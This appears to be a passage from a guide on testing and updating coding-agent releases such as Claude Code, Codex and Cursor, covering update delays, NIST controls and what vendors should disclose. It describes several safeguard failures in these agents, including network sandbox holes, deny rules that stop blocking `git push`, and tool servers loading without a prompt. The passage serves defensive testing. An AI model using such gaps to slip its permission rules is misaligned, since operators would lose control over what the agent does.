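Delaying a release gives the company and other users time to find new faults, but it also leaves old ones unrepaired for longer. A company on the `stable` channel would have received each of the April 2026 repairs to hook overrides about a week late. A public repair can also draw attention to the fault, since anyone can compare the old and new code. Anthropic repaired the second network sandbox fault in its public library four days before the Claude Code release that included the repair.

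If vendors reliably marked security repairs, the company could install those quickly and hold everything else for longer. Several repairs described earlier had no such mark, so any release might contain one. This argues for a short limit on every delay. For example:

| Stage | Ordinary release | Known security repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests | Day of release | Within hours |
| Live-model tests | Day of release | Same day, alongside the rollout |
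| Trial on a few machines | Days 1 to 3 | A few hours |
| All developers | Day 4 | Same day or the next |

Even an urgent repair should go through the scripted tests, because they take little time and a hurried repair can break something else.

The hardest case is a release that repairs a serious fault but fails one of the company's own tests. Suppose the new version closes a hole in the network sandbox but no longer blocks `git push`. The company can install it and prevent pushes to its remote another way, by removing the credentials that developers' machines use to push. If no such substitute exists, it can run the agent in a container or suspend its use until the next release.

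Soldani recommends a full review every three months, or before any important decision. The review includes reading the changelog, comparing the documentation with the previous copy, and retesting security controls. Anthropic added 41 documentation pages and removed 29 between the two editions of the handbook, which were less than three months apart. A quarterly review helps find new features that need rules, but it is far too infrequent for checking whether existing rules work.

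A small team doesn't need the whole process. Soldani argues that a two-person group with careful release checks is better off than a large company that has never tested a deny rule. With one canary per rule and a short script that runs after each update, such a group would have caught several of the faults in Claude Code, including the empty network list.

### What the NIST standards ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, revision 5, 2020). Federal agencies have to select controls from it, and many companies use it voluntarily. It doesn't mention coding agents, but five of its controls match parts of this routine:

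| Control | What it requires | Corresponding step |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3(2) | Test and document changes before completing them | Run the suite before developers receive a release |
| CM-4(2) | After a change, verify that affected controls still work as intended | Repeat the tests on the trial machines |
| CA-7 | Monitor controls continuously, at intervals the organisation sets | Scheduled tests, telemetry and alerts |
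| SI-2 | Test security updates, and install them within a set time | The limit on delays |
| SI-6 | Verify that security functions work, and respond when they don't | Exit if the sandbox can't start |

CM-4(2) is the closest match because it requires checking that a control produces the desired outcome, not only that someone has configured it. A screenshot of the deny rules therefore wouldn't satisfy it, but an effect test with a negative control could provide the evidence. SI-2 supports both sides of the argument about delays because it requires organisations to test updates and to install them on time.

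Soldani maps the handbook's advice to 17 external frameworks. The list includes several NIST publications but not SP 800-53, so an organisation that follows SP 800-53 has to do that mapping itself.

Another NIST publication covers the policy rather than the installed program. *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (SP 800-192, 2017), by Vincent Hu, Rick Kuhn and Dylan Yaga, explains how to check whether a formal policy has its intended properties. The methods include model checking, in which a program searches a model's possible states for a violation, and combinatorial testing, which the six set-ups above use in a simple form. Cedar's comparison of two policies serves the same purpose.

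### What vendors must supply

Operators can test only the behaviour they know about. The cases in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor point to five things that vendors should provide:

| What operators need | OpenAI, for Codex | Anthropic, for Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| An advisory for each affected product | Yes for the 2025 sandbox fault; declined for the Docker issue | For some faults; refused one for Claude Code when the fault was in its sandbox library |
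| Security repairs marked in the changelog | Not consistently | Not consistently |
| Rules that keep their meaning | A retired approval setting stops Codex with an error | Some meanings have changed without a warning at startup |
| A command that tests a decision without running the action | Yes, for command rules only | None evident |
| Published tests of enforcement | The gate's code is public | Only the sandbox library's code is public |

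An advisory should name every product that contains the fault, including products that only bundle the faulty component. Cursor's record is also mixed. Several faults have CVE entries, but the one that let commands run before the trust prompt has no advisory.

A changelog entry for a permission repair should state which rule failed, which versions were affected, and whether the rule had worked before. Operators could then decide within minutes whether to shorten their normal delay before updating. They would also know whether an old test should have caught the fault. The published record of Claude Code's symbolic-link repairs doesn't show this.

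Operators may find it harder to notice a change in what a rule means than a fault. Some companies used Claude Code's list of allowed tool servers to block certain servers they had deployed themselves. From version 2.1.259, Claude Code stopped applying the list to most of these servers. According to Soldani, the blocked servers then loaded without a prompt or notice the first time each user started a newer version. Claude Code could have shown a warning, because it already had both lists. OpenAI handled the removal of its `untrusted` approval policy better, since Codex would not start until someone changed the old setting.

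Sandbox read rules are another example. On 31 August 2026, the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* stated that a rule allowing reads overrides one denying them. Soldani wrote in November that the rule with the more specific path takes precedence, so a denial for `.env` files still applies inside a home folder that the agent may read. Under the university's description, the agent could read those files. Anthropic may have changed the behaviour, or the university may have simplified its description. Testing whether the agent can read one canary `.env` file in that folder would show which description fits an installed version.

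The most useful addition would be a complete dry-run command. It would accept any proposed tool call, load the same settings as a real session, and return the decision with the rule and file responsible for it. It should cover file paths, hosts, hooks and permission modes as well as shell commands. Operators could then check thousands of cases without a model or a disposable machine, and would need effect tests only to confirm that the program carries out the decisions.

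Vendors could also publish the tests they use for their gates and sandboxes, with results for every release. Operators could then run the same tests on their own machines, where the operating system and settings differ from the vendor's. Published tests could show attackers which cases the vendor hasn't considered, but attackers can already study the installed program, which is how Li found faults in eight agents. A vendor can also keep the test for a new fault private until most users have the fix, then publish it so that operators can check later releases for the fault.
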